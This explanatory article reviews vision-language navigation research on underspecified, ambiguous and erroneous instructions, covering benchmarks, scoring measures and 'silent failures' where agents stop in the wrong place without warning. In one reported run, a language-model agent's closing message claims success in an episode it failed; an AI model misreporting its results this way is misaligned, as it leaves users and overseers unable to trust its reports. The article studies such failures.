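# Underspecified instructions and silent failures in vision-language navigation

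## How language-guided navigation works and how it fails without warning

In vision-language navigation (VLN), a computer program called an agent uses camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to reach a place in a building. The agent usually moves through a photographic scan of a real house or office, but sometimes it steers a physical robot. It has no floor plan, and in most tests it has never been in the building before. Researchers hope to develop a household robot, or a guide for people who cannot see well, that can take directions the way a visitor would.

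Directions from real people have gaps. An instruction is underspecified when its words and the current view are not enough to identify the intended route or goal. A visitor with such directions hesitates or asks someone, but most agents pick a route, stop somewhere and end the task without doing either. A bystander cannot tell from their movements whether they stopped in the right place. This happens partly because of how agents choose their moves and partly because of how researchers score them.

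### From the instruction to STOP

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) set the form of the task that most later work has kept. The agent receives the whole instruction at the start. One example leads upstairs, past a piano and along a hallway, and ends "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The antlers are a landmark, an object or room named in the instruction to guide the agent. The agent also receives an image of what is in front of its camera. At each step, it uses the instruction, the image and some memory of earlier steps to choose whether to turn the camera, go to a nearby spot or stop. The simulator then returns the view from the new position, and the cycle repeats.

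The STOP action ends the episode, and the agent's position at that moment determines the result. Anderson and colleagues required the agent to choose when to stop because they thought stopping showed that it had understood the instruction. But the agent issues the same STOP whether it has found the place described in the instruction or run out of places to try.

Their dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), holds 21,567 instructions for 7,189 paths through 90 scanned buildings. The instructions average 29 words and the paths about 10 metres. The agent moves between fixed camera points roughly 2.25 metres apart, so a path takes four to six moves. Paid online workers viewed each route and wrote directions for "a smart robot". Each path has three sets of directions, which differ a good deal in detail. For one route through an office building, two writers name office 359 as the goal, while the third says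 only to turn left and enter the first room on the left. When other workers followed such instructions through the simulator, they reached the goal 86.4% of the time. Anderson and colleagues point out that in ordinary life people also use gestures and dialogue to clear up ambiguity, but neither is available in the task.

R2R-CE uses the same instructions but removes the fixed points. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) argued that hopping between fixed points reveals the building's layout and spares the agent from steering. In their version, the agent moves freely using four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop. An average path takes about 56 actions, and the agent can get stuck on furniture. Their best agent succeeded in 32% of episodes in new buildings. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues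 (2026) report success rates of 82 to 83% for the best general-purpose models on a sample of 100 episodes.

*REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to how people talk to a helper. Its 21,702 instructions average 18 words and name a distant object without describing the whole route, as in "Push in the bar chair, in the kitchen, by the oven." The agent has to reach the chair and mark it in the image, but does not have to move it, and it may answer only once per episode. A typical goal position has about seven objects within reach of the camera, so an agent can walk to the right room and still pick the wrong object.

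Researchers mostly report results on these datasets' unseen validation split, which contains episodes in buildings the agent did not encounter in training.

### What the scores record

Four measures recur in nearly every experiment. Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, within 3 metres in R2R. Oracle success rate (OSR) is the share in which it came that close at any moment, even if it stopped elsewhere. Navigation error (NE) is the average distance in metres between the stopping place and the goal. The last measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), comes from a working group whose recommendations appeared as Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. For N episodes it is

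$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the path the agent took.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres, and the agent wanders for 20 metres before stopping 1 metre from the goal. The episode counts as a full success for SR but earns only 10/20 = 0.5 for SPL, and the navigation error is 1 metre. If the agent instead passes within 1 metre of the goal and stops 6 metres away after the same 20 metres, SR and SPL fall to zero and the error is 6 metres, but OSR still counts the episode as a success. A large gap between OSR and SR therefore suggests that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop, as *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues,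 2026) notes.

All four measures use only positions, so an agent that guessed gets the same scores as one that recognised the goal if both stop in the same place.

### Why doubt does not show in the agent's movements

In a standard agent, a neural network gives every available move a raw score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the agent makes the move with the highest number. Krantz and colleagues state this rule explicitly, the first R2R agent used it at test time, and *ULN* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same rule for two later and much stronger agents.

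An agent told to go through the door may see two doors. If it assigns them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, it goes through the first door exactly as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. The raw scores differ by about 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, but only their order affects how the agent moves. After three such near-ties in a row, the agent would have about a 13% chance of being on the right path, if the probabilities could be trusted, yet its movement would show no sign of uncertainty.

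The agent also has no other way to express the tie, because none of the four actions in R2R-CE means "I cannot tell". Softmax assigns the four actions probabilities that sum to 1, so even when the agent has no idea which action is right, the output either favors one or is a tie that the program breaks arbitrarily.

A designer can read the scores before the agent discards them, and Feng and colleagues trained an extra module to estimate uncertainty partly from these scores. This helps only when the scores reflect the uncertainty. An agent that has seen one door, but not a second one around the corner, may well give the first a score of 0.99 because it has no other door to compare it with.

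### Four ways for an instruction to fall short

"Unclear instruction" covers several different problems, and they call for different responses. The examples here are invented.

| Condition | Instruction | The building | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail missing but recoverable | "Wait by the piano." | One piano, two rooms away and out of sight | Looking into the nearby rooms |
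| Detail missing and not recoverable | "Wait in the bedroom upstairs." | Three bedrooms upstairs | An answer from the person who gave the instruction |
| Wrong detail | "Leave the kitchen, turn left and stop in the study." | The study is on the right | Noticing that the left turn leads to a laundry room, then trying the other side |
| Named object absent | "Stop beside the aquarium in the hall." | The hall has no aquarium | Searching the hall and reporting that the aquarium is not there |

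In the piano example, the agent has to keep searching. Feng and colleagues had people shorten R2R instructions in stages, until one long route description had become a single sentence about a bathroom door next to a room with a green table. Other people could still find most of the goals by exploring. In the house with three bedrooms, exploring can show the agent that the instruction is ambiguous, but even after inspecting all three rooms, it will know no more about which one the speaker meant.

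When one detail in an instruction is wrong, the other details often reveal the error. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) give the example of an instruction to leave the bathroom, turn right, and then turn left at the big clock. When they changed "right" to "left", the agent went the wrong way and stopped in the wrong place, although it had never passed a big clock. It was not designed to treat the missing clock as a reason to turn back. According to Taioli and colleagues, earlier methods for R2R-CE all assumed the instruction was exact.

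The instruction that mentions the absent aquarium is a false-premise instruction, which names something that isn't where the instruction says it is. This is the hardest of the four to confirm from inside the building, because an agent that hasn't found the aquarium may not have looked in the right place. The agent has to decide when it has searched enough.

The wording of an instruction does not by itself show whether it is ambiguous. "The room with French doors" is a good description in a house with one such room but ambiguous in a house with two. Qi and colleagues encountered this problem when they collected REVERIE, so they gave their writers extra information about rooms and objects to keep the instructions unambiguous in buildings with similar ones. Someone speaking from memory has no such help. The agent is in a worse position still, because in an unfamiliar building it cannot know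 at the start how many rooms have French doors. If it stops in the first one, it never sees the second, and everything it has seen agrees with the instruction, so a check for contradictions between the instruction and the camera images would find none.

### Silent and visible failure

A failure is silent when the agent stops in the wrong place or names the wrong object and gives no sign that anything went wrong. It is visible when somebody could notice it as it happens, for instance because the agent runs out of steps, produces no plan or reports that it did not find the target. A person can then step in, whereas a robot that fails silently goes on to clean, fetch or deliver in the wrong room.

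Krantz and colleagues show a silent failure in which the agent should have passed the kitchen but headed for the wrong windows and stopped at the nearest couch. *VLN-MME* (2025) includes visible failures, such as one agent that gets close to its goal and then circles on a staircase, and another that produces a command the simulator cannot parse. Physical robots can also collide with things. Wang and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the robot hit something, which happened in 51 of 100 episodes with a system that relied on a single forward camera and in 7 of 100 with a system that also had a panoramic camera, a laser scanner and a map.

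Missing information can lead to either kind of failure. Wang and colleagues also tested instructions that stated an intention or asked the robot to double back, many of them without a clear cue for where to stop. The robots often passed through the right area and kept going until they reached the step limit. So an instruction without a stopping cue may produce a visible failure, whereas one that fits two similar rooms gives the agent a plausible place to stop.

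Most benchmarks do not count silent failures separately from episodes in which the agent never stops. The 2018 working group recommended counting an episode as unsuccessful if the agent never signals completion, so it scores zero, the same as a confident stop in the wrong room. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats both a wrong end point and an exceeded step limit as task failures. An agent with a 60% success rate could therefore have failed silently in 40 of 100 episodes, or in none. OSR does not separate the two either, because it credits an agent that passes the goal whether it then stops next door or circles until time runs out. Separating them requires checking the logs to see how each episode ended.

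Zhou and colleagues examined one run of Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 R2R-CE episodes with unmodified benchmark instructions. The model failed 18 episodes. In all 18, it issued STOP before reaching the 500-move limit, between 3 and 34 metres from the goal. In seven of them, it had chosen the wrong object or opening when several could have matched the instruction. For example, one instruction referred to "the glass info panes". The model mistook the first glass display case it saw for them and stopped there, 9.5 metres from the goal, with 444 moves unused.

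All 18 failures were silent if judged by the agent's movements alone. But this agent also writes a closing message, and in 15 of the 18 it wrote that it could not confirm its arrival. In two more it wrote that it had not reached the goal, and in one it claimed success. Another instance of the same model sorted these messages and no human checked the result, so the exact split deserves some caution. The tally also covers only failed episodes, and hedges are useful as warnings only if they are less common in successful ones. Still, a language model can express doubt in words, which it cannot do with the four available actions. The success rate does not reflect these messages, and a robot that acts only on STOP would ignore them.

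SR counts some silent failures as successes. A robot told to stop once it is out of the door may halt just inside and still pass because it is less than 3 metres from the goal. Wang and colleagues therefore had people judge whether each final position also satisfied the instruction. With this added requirement, success fell from 51% to 37% for the system with the laser scanner and map.

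## Removing route details step by step: the R2R-ULN experiment

To measure the effect of a missing detail, a researcher has to keep the building, starting point and goal the same and change only the instructions. Feng and colleagues did this by taking routes from R2R and having people rewrite the directions for each one at three levels of detail. They named the result R2R-ULN, short for underspecified vision-and-language navigation, and tested both people and agents on it. Comparing scores on R2R and REVERIE would not isolate the effect, because REVERIE has different goals and an object to identify at the end.

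### One route in four wordings

Feng and colleagues chose about 1,600 of the longest instructions in R2R's validation data, covering 917 paths, and gave each one to three annotators to rewrite. After discarding poor rewrites, they had 3,282 instructions at each level, about two thirds of them in unseen buildings.

An annotator first trimmed whatever seemed redundant, such as repetition, excessive detail or directional phrases. The annotator then cut one or two more phrases that mentioned objects, leaving only part of the route. For the shortest version, the annotator was told the type of room and the floor where the route ended, and wrote one sentence naming the destination. The table shows one instruction, paraphrased, at every level. The counts are average numbers of tokens (roughly words) over the whole dataset.

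| Level | The instruction | Length | Direction words | Object words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Turn around, cross the kitchen and take the stairs on the right. At the top, turn left and follow the hallway. Stop at the painting on the right-hand wall. | 38.6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed | Cross the kitchen and climb the stairs. Follow the hallway and stop at the painting on the wall. | 27.3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
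| Partial route | Climb the stairs, follow the hallway and stop at the painting on the wall. | 18.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Destination only | Stop at the painting on the wall along the hallway. | 8.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Some of the words the annotators trimmed as redundant may not be redundant. The trimmed version of this instruction no longer tells the agent which way to turn at the top of the stairs or which wall the painting hangs on. If the hallway runs in both directions and has several paintings, the agent needs those details. In another case, the full instruction mentioned two flights of stairs and the trimmed one mentioned only the stairs, which matters in a building with more than two floors. More than half of all direction words are removed at this level.

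The destination-only sentence omits the most detail, but it can also add information. In the painting example, it doesn't mention the stairs, so an agent that starts on the lower floor has no hint that it must climb. In the example with two flights of stairs, the full directions ended at an unnamed room, but the annotator knew the room type and wrote that the agent should go downstairs to the lounge.

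### How people and agents did

Feng and colleagues drew 250 routes at random and had online workers follow all four wordings in the simulator. Workers earned 50 cents per attempt and another 30 cents for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The agents were HAMT (History Aware Multimodal Transformer), a neural network that keeps a record of all its earlier views, and Recurrent VLN-BERT, which compresses its history into a running summary. Both had trained only on full R2R instructions. The table gives results for unseen buildings, in per cent.

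| | Full | Trimmed | Partial route | Destination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, SR | 86 | 82 | 82 | 75 |
| People, SPL | 72 | 68 | 65 | 58 |
| HAMT, SR | not reported | 56.4 | 44.6 | 35.1 |
| VLN-BERT, SR | not reported | 50.2 | 44.2 | 32.7 |

With 250 attempts per level, the drop in human success from 86% to 82% could be chance. The drop from 86% to 75% is too large for that, so people do worse without the route description. Still, they found three goals in four from a sentence of about nine words. In most of these instructions, someone willing to look around could recover the missing details. HAMT reached barely a third of the goals, so in at least 40 of every 100 destination-only episodes it failed where a person would be expected to succeed.

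People searched more as the directions got shorter. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average efficiency of the successful attempts, which falls from 0.84 with full instructions to 0.77 with the destination only. But averaged over the shortened instructions, people walked only two metres further than HAMT (15.0 versus 13.0) and succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for HAMT. The extra walking can't account for a gap of 36 points. People presumably chose better places to look, since they know that a bathroom is more likely to be off a bedroom than off a garage.

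Results from agents designed to explore support this reading. In *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to decide when and where to explore, because instructions can be ambiguous. When Feng and colleagues ran it on R2R-ULN, it walked 19.4 metres on average and succeeded in 32.2% of episodes, worse than HAMT. Another exploring agent, SSM, walked 26.6 metres and succeeded in 39.8%.

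Familiar buildings did not help HAMT much either when the instruction gave only the destination. In buildings from its training data, HAMT scored 64.7% with trimmed instructions and 57.6% with partial routes, 8 and 13 points higher than in unseen buildings. With the destination only, the advantage shrank to less than 4 points (38.7% against 35.1%). A person who had followed hundreds of routes through a house would know where its lounge was. HAMT evidently did not learn this from its training, or could not use what it had learned when the instruction contained no route.

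### The missing full-instruction score

The agents' scores on ordinary R2R, 66.2% for HAMT and 61.4% for VLN-BERT, are not a reliable baseline for measuring their decline on R2R-ULN. R2R-ULN contains only the longest instructions, which may well belong to harder routes. Feng and colleagues report no scores for the full versions of these instructions, so HAMT's drop from 66.2% to 56.4% mixes the effect of shortening the instructions with the effect of using a different sample.

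Abraham, Garg and Dayoub (2024), in *To Ask or Not to Ask?*, come closest to filling the gap. They tested HAMT and DUET on the full and short wordings of the same R2R-ULN trajectories in unseen buildings. DUET is an agent that maps the places it has seen and can return to any of them. They report SPL and navigation error but no success rate.

| | SPL, full | SPL, short | Error, full | Error, short |
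|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 43.8% | 31.6% | 5.46 m | 7.11 m |
| DUET | 54.5% | 47.4% | 3.86 m | 5.30 m |

Their short wordings seem to be the destination-only ones, because HAMT's scores on them nearly match those of Feng and colleagues (SPL 31.1%, error 7.18 metres). But on the full wordings, HAMT's SPL is far below the 61.5% it reached on ordinary R2R. If these scores are taken at face value, more than half of the fall from ordinary R2R to destination-only instructions came from the choice of routes, and the rest came from the missing words.

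That is probably too strong. The averages in Feng and colleagues' results imply that HAMT had an SPL of about 44% on trimmed and partial instructions combined, the same as Abraham and colleagues measured with complete ones. The lost words presumably made some difference, so the two teams' versions of HAMT or their samples must have differed. Comparisons within one set of results are safer. Between trimmed and destination-only instructions, the success rate fell by 21 points for HAMT, 17.5 for VLN-BERT and 7 for people. Losing the route description therefore lowers agents' success rates more than people's, though by less than the figure of 66.2 suggests.

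DUET's scores fell less than HAMT's in both columns. Its map may be the reason, since an agent that can go back to a door it passed earlier can recover from a bad guess. But the two agents differ in other ways, so a single pair of scores cannot show whether the map made the difference.

### Short instructions and early stops

Feng and colleagues do not report how the failed episodes ended, so the share of silent failures is unknown. Judging by the path lengths, most of the failures were probably confident stops in the wrong place. With destination-only instructions, HAMT walked 13.4 metres on average, or about six moves between camera points, and finished 7.2 metres from the goal. An agent that circled until its steps ran out would have walked much farther.

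Most of the older agents in the comparison walked less as the instructions became shorter, although the goals were just as far away. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, where long instructions usually went with long paths, so the agents wrongly learned to treat a short instruction as a sign of a short path. They stopped earlier instead of searching longer, and an early stop is one of the hardest failures for a bystander to notice. HAMT and VLN-BERT mostly avoided this and walked slightly further when given only the destination.

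The agent sometimes failed even when the instruction included the information it needed. In the example that ends in the lounge, the trimmed and partial versions still told the agent to go down the stairs, but Feng and colleagues show the standard agent wandering around its starting floor. With the destination-only version, it went downstairs but kept descending and missed the lounge. The annotators rephrased instructions as well as deleting details, so R2R-ULN partly measures how well an agent copes with unfamiliar phrasing. Some rewrites are also clumsy. One published example includes the phrase "enter the room a green table", which a person can easily correct.

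### Which wording people would choose

An agent that needs full directions would be less of a problem if people liked giving them. To check whether they do, Feng and colleagues paired 600 shortened instructions with their full versions and showed them to workers with images of the start and the goal. When asked which instruction was the more practical expression in daily life, workers chose the trimmed version 55% of the time, the partial route 63% and the destination only 68%. When asked which they would prefer to speak to a robot, considering "applicability and efficiency", they chose the shortened versions 57%, 59% and 66% of the time, in the same order.

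The mention of efficiency nudges people towards the shorter version, and neither question included a warning that a robot might get lost more often with it. People who had dealt with a lost robot several times might answer differently. Even so, the agents scored worst on the wording people liked best.

### Whether practice with short instructions is enough

The agents may have done poorly on nine-word instructions only because they had trained on paragraphs of step-by-step directions. If so, training them on short instructions should fix most of the problem.

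Feng and colleagues tested this by shortening every R2R training instruction to its last sentence and training new agents on the result. HAMT's success rate on destination-only instructions rose from 35.1% to 37.6%, and VLN-BERT's from 32.7% to 36.5%, but HAMT's success rate on ordinary R2R fell from 66.2% to 57.1%. Training HAMT on a mix of full instructions and last sentences gave 36.3% on destination-only instructions and 63.8% on ordinary R2R, each slightly lower than when it trained only on that type of instruction.

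Training closed 2.5 points of the 40-point gap between HAMT and people, who scored 75% on the same kind of instruction. Adding more short text did not help either. When Feng and colleagues trained an agent on the last sentences combined with instructions from REVERIE, it reached 32.3%. With SOON, another dataset of descriptions of distant targets, it reached 34.0%. They suspect that instructions that also ask the agent to locate an object are noisy training data for pure navigation.

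The test has a weakness, because an instruction's last sentence does not always fully describe the destination. The last sentence of the painting instruction would keep the painting and the right-hand wall but lose the hallway, which the R2R-ULN annotator included. Better training examples might therefore have helped more. It is also unclear how much an agent can learn from such examples, because part of the training rewards it for copying a teacher program that knows the goal and takes the shortest path. The teacher never looks into a wrong room and comes back out, so the agent has no searching to copy.

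### A classifier, two sub-networks and a look through the door

The first part of the remedy Feng and colleagues proposed is a classifier that sorts instructions into route descriptions (full, trimmed or partial) and bare destinations. It converts each word to a list of numbers, averages the lists and passes the result through a single neural network layer. It is right about 85% of the time. Some of its mistakes are harmless or even useful, because a few partial-route instructions are so short that the agent does better when it treats them as destinations. Abraham and colleagues object that the classifier reads only the text, although vagueness depends on both the instruction and its surroundings.

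The agent then switches one of its components depending on the classifier's output. To find out which component to switch, Feng and colleagues took an agent trained on full instructions and replaced its components one at a time with those of an agent trained on last sentences. In VLN-BERT, replacing the text encoder, which turns the instruction into numbers, made the most difference, raising the destination-only score from 32.7% to 36.6%. In HAMT, replacing the text encoder made no difference, but replacing the layers that combine text with images raised the score from 35.1% to 38.7%.

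The researchers then trained a second copy of the network's critical part, which they call a granularity-specific sub-network, on the last sentences of instructions. They kept the rest of the network frozen. The sub-network increases the agent's size by 25 to 38% and its training time by 30%, but it avoids the trade-off seen with mixed training. VLN-BERT reached 37.8% on destination-only instructions and HAMT reached 38.8%, and both stayed within a point of their original scores on ordinary R2R.

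The remaining part is a small network that computes an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 at each step of the walk. Its inputs are the scores for the available moves and the attention weights, which set how strongly each word of the instruction counts at that moment. Feng and colleagues trained the network by randomly deleting clauses from R2R instructions, running an agent on what was left and marking each step where the agent departed from the teacher's route. The uncertainty score therefore predicts whether the next move will be wrong, whatever the cause.

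If the score exceeds 0.5, the agent looks ahead before committing itself. It tries each of the most promising moves, continues for K further steps and checks how well the next moves fit the instruction from there. Each candidate move c then gets a total

$$V(c) = s_0(c) + \gamma\, s_1(c) + \gamma^2 s_2(c) + \dots + \gamma^K s_K(c)$$

and the agent makes the move with the highest total. Here s₀(c) is the raw score of the move itself, s₁(c) is the best raw score available one step after it, and so on up to K steps. The constant γ sets the weight of what the agent finds there. Feng and colleagues used K = 1 and γ = 1.2, so the agent looks one step beyond each candidate and gives that step slightly more weight than its first impression.

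Suppose an agent is told to go through the door and stop by the piano, but it sees two doors, with raw scores of 2.04 for the left and 2.00 for the right. It would go left without lookahead. When it looks ahead, it finds that the best next move scores 1.00 behind the left door and 1.50 behind the right one, where the piano is visible. The left door's total is then 2.04 + 1.2 × 1.00 = 3.24 and the right door's is 2.00 + 1.2 × 1.50 = 3.80, so the agent goes right.

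Now suppose both rooms contain a piano and both next moves score 1.50. The totals are 3.84 and 3.80, so the agent goes left on the same 0.04 margin as before. Looking through the doors helps when it reveals the missing detail. When both rooms fit the instruction equally well, looking confirms that the instruction is ambiguous, but the agent still proceeds as if it were clear.

Feng and colleagues also hold the agent's memory at its earlier state during a lookahead. Each new view normally shifts the agent's attention to the next clause of the instruction, but with its memory held, the agent keeps checking for the piano. Combined with the other parts, this added 1.7 points on destination-only instructions.

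### The price of looking

Every look through a door lengthens the agent's path, which lowers SPL. Feng and colleagues varied the threshold at which VLN-BERT starts to explore and measured success (SR) and efficiency (SPL). The agent never explores at a threshold of 1.00 and treats every step as uncertain at 0.00. Each cell gives SR followed by SPL, in per cent.

| Threshold | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
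|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 51.0 / 45.6 | 51.5 / 44.0 | 52.6 / 36.9 | 53.9 / 25.7 | 53.2 / 13.7 |
| Partial route | 45.1 / 40.4 | 45.7 / 38.6 | 47.4 / 32.5 | 48.5 / 23.8 | 46.5 / 12.1 |
| Destination only | 37.8 / 33.5 | 38.5 / 31.3 | 39.5 / 25.6 | 39.9 / 18.2 | 38.0 / 9.2 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.50, the agent's success rate rises by about 2 points, but its SPL falls by 8 to 9 points and its average path grows from 13 to 23 metres. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds at most another 1.3 points of success, with another large loss of efficiency, and treating every step as uncertain makes the success rate fall again. On destination-only instructions, the agent never exceeds 40% success however much it explores, while people reach 75%. Looking one step ahead does not reveal a bathroom three rooms away, and the same network that gave an uncertain prediction from the old view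 also evaluates the new one.

Lookahead helped HAMT even less. On the shortened instructions overall, it raised the success rate from 43.5% to 44.6% but more than doubled the path length, from 12.9 to 28.3 metres. On ordinary R2R, it lowered the success rate by about a point and SPL from 60.7% to 41.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore switch exploration off for full instructions, which requires knowing in advance whether an instruction is full.

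Feng and colleagues also examined when the uncertainty score is reliable, using a teacher that put the agent back on course after each wrong move. The score was least accurate between the first and second corrections, when an agent that has gone slightly wrong could still recover. After the third correction, the agent went wrong at almost every step. Errors lead to more errors because once the agent is in the wrong place, the rest of the instruction describes things it cannot see. They therefore allowed at most three lookaheads per episode, so that the agent uses them early.

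None of this makes a failure easier to notice. The uncertainty score prompts the agent to look around, but the agent then picks the option with the highest total and ends the episode with the usual STOP. About 60 of 100 destination-only episodes still fail, and the user never learns that the score was high. Abraham and colleagues later used R2R-ULN to train a module that requests help when the agent is uncertain.

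### Newer models

HAMT and VLN-BERT date from 2021, and there appears to be no published rerun of R2R-ULN with a model from 2025 or 2026. Feng and colleagues released the data, but their project page lists no later results. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap remains for the general-purpose models that now succeed in more than 80% of a sample of ordinary R2R-CE episodes. These models start with far more knowledge of how houses are laid out, and the human results suggest that such knowledge helps.

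Recent benchmarks vary the amount of detail in other ways. *VLN-MME* switches from R2R, which describes full routes, to REVERIE, which refers to distant objects, and then to a third dataset that names only an object category. *VLNVerse* (2025) has separate tasks for step-by-step directions and for goals described by their properties. These designs show how a model performs on each kind of request, but comparing two tasks does not isolate the effect of deleting words from one instruction.

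Peng, Wang and colleagues ran the nearest recent equivalent for *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026). They took 174 R2R-CE episodes and kept only the last part of each instruction, leaving the starting position and goal unchanged. The success rate of their own agent, which combines two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each and has no navigation-specific training, fell from 29.3% to 18.1%. AwareVLN, a much stronger agent that was trained on navigation data, also succeeded less often, as did a third system.

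Peng and colleagues suggest that their agent explores like a human when the route description is removed, because its path then matched the reference route slightly better. This is hard to accept because the agent walked 19.4 metres with the full instruction but 11.3 metres with the last part alone. It searched less and stopped sooner, much like the older agents on R2R-ULN, and a shorter path can match the reference route better just because it contains less wandering. Peng and colleagues did not test people on the shortened instructions, so it is unclear how many of the 174 goals anyone could have found.

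## Deleting or swapping single landmarks and direction words

Feng and colleagues cut turns, objects and rooms from the same instructions, so their results cannot show which missing word hurt performance. Other researchers have hidden or changed only one kind of word and left the rest of the instruction intact. If some words matter more than others, a person giving directions could take more care over them, and a designer could have the agent check them first.

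### Hiding one kind of word

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested trained agents on instructions with object or direction words blanked out. They counted every noun as an object word, so "hallway" qualifies as well as "table", and used six direction words: left, right, back, front, forward and stop. Because any blank makes an instruction harder to read, they also ran a control with the same number of blanks in random places. The table gives the percentage change in success rate relative to each agent's score on the untouched instructions, so a 20% fall from a success rate of 50% means a new rate of 40%.

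| Agent and dataset | Object words | Control for objects | Direction words | Control for directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | −36 | −31 | −23 | −11 |
| FAST, R2R | −38 | −26 | −23 | −12 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT, R2R | −21 | −8 | −15 | −4 |
| PREVALENT, R2R | −20 | −8 | −11 | −3 |
| CLIP-ViL, RxR | −48 | −35 | −39 | −14 |
| HAMT, RxR | −32 | −23 | −28 | −9 |

RxR, short for Room-Across-Room, is a dataset with longer and less direct paths than R2R. Its English instructions average 111 words.

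Hiding the object words reduced every agent's performance more than hiding the direction words. But an average R2R instruction contains nearly six object words and only about two direction words. Per word, hiding direction words reduced the R2R agents' performance one and a half to two times as much as hiding object words. This is a rough calculation, because the effects of hiding several words may not add up evenly, and "stop" affects when the agent halts rather than where it turns.

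Some of the damage comes from the blanks themselves. In the controls, EnvDrop lost 31% of its successes to random blanks, only slightly less than the 36% it lost to missing object words. Agents may cope better if they have practised with blanks. Zhu and colleagues found that hiding direction words cut the task completion of agents on city streets by 45 to 90%. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) hid direction words during training as well as testing. Its agent also did worse but still performed well, probably because it had learned to infer the turns from the rest of the instruction.

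Hiding number words made little difference indoors. In RxR instructions that contained any, it lowered success by 4 to 5%, compared with 3 to 6% for hiding random words. These instructions have about two number words in 135, so the other details may usually be enough to identify "the third door".

In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) added a test that swapped "left" and "right" wherever they appeared. The table shows percentage success rates on R2R in unseen buildings.

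| Agent | Unchanged | No nouns | No "left" or "right" | "Left" and "right" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLN-BERT (path-ranking) | 55.9 | 43.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| AirBert (path-ranking) | 66.5 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | 62.8 | 43.9 | 54.7 | 46.7 |

The path-ranking VLN-BERT works differently from Recurrent VLN-BERT, despite the similar name. It receives up to 30 complete candidate paths and picks the one that best matches the instruction. If only one path passes a piano, the model can identify it from the word "piano" and ignore the turn directions, and the swap results suggest that it does. A robot in an unfamiliar building cannot choose a path this way, because it would have to walk all the candidate paths first.

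Hahn and colleagues tried to make VLN-BERT rely more on directions. They added 6,000 computer-generated instructions with many turns and few objects, but the model still did not respond to swapped direction words. Extra training in filling in hidden spatial words and detecting paths in the wrong order helped slightly, and the swap then lowered success from 60.6% to 57.4%.

### One wrong word

People seldom leave out a direction, but they do say "left" when they mean "right" or remember a chair as a sofa. Taioli and colleagues imitated such mix-ups in R2RIE-CE, a version of the R2R-CE unseen validation split with deliberate errors.

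A direction error replaces a word or phrase with its opposite, such as left with right, "go up" with "go down", or "into" with "out of". An object error replaces an object with another often found in the same room, so a chair could become a sofa but not a toilet. A room error replaces a room with one that is often next door, such as a bedroom with a bathroom. The list of neighbouring rooms was compiled from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and edited by hand, so it describes typical houses rather than the building in the episode. Each altered instruction is paired with its correct original, which gives 1,609 pairs for directions and 793 for the set with all three errors.

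They tested BEVBert, a map-building agent that was then the best on R2R-CE. Relative to the correct instructions, one wrong direction word lowered its success rate by 18.64%, one wrong object by 8.47%, one wrong room by 6.66%, a wrong object and a wrong room together by 11.47%, and all three errors by 30.64%. The team's later results imply absolute drops from about 58% to 48% for one wrong direction word and from about 62% to 43% for all three errors. The episodes partly differ between error types, because an instruction that mentions no room cannot have a wrong one, so the small difference between objects and rooms may not mean much.

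Unlike Taioli and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect for objects than for directions. Taioli and colleagues suspect that the fixed camera points in R2R make turns less important. The number of altered words is a simpler explanation, since Zhu and colleagues hid about six objects at once and Taioli and colleagues changed one. Per word, directions matter more in both experiments. Recurrent VLN-BERT also moves between fixed points, yet it lost 16 percentage points when Hahn and colleagues swapped left and right.

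The goal itself stays valid in R2RIE-CE, unlike in *VLN-NF* (2026), where the final target is absent.

### A gap or a contradiction

When a word is missing, an agent can still guess correctly. At a junction with two exits and no direction word, it would go the right way half the time by chance, whereas an agent that follows a wrong word would go the wrong way every time. The results for Recurrent VLN-BERT fit this explanation, since hiding "left" and "right" lowered its score by 8 points and swapping them lowered it by 16. Zhu and colleagues found something similar for objects: agents built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, did worse with a random wrong object than with a blank.

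But an agent can sometimes detect a wrong word from its surroundings. In Taioli and colleagues' example with the big clock, the clock's absence was evidence of the wrong turn. The bedroom and bed at the end of the instruction are less useful for detecting the error because they are easy to find in most houses.

If the speaker had forgotten to mention the clock, the agent would have had no such evidence. A landmark therefore helps the agent check the directions that come before it. Without the landmark, the agent may not notice that one of those directions is wrong.

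An instruction with a wrong word can still match the scene. A living room with a chair often has a sofa too, so an agent told to stop at the sofa may find one and stop a few metres from the intended chair. Since R2R allows an error of 3 metres, the agent might even succeed. This may partly explain why object errors hurt performance less than direction errors.

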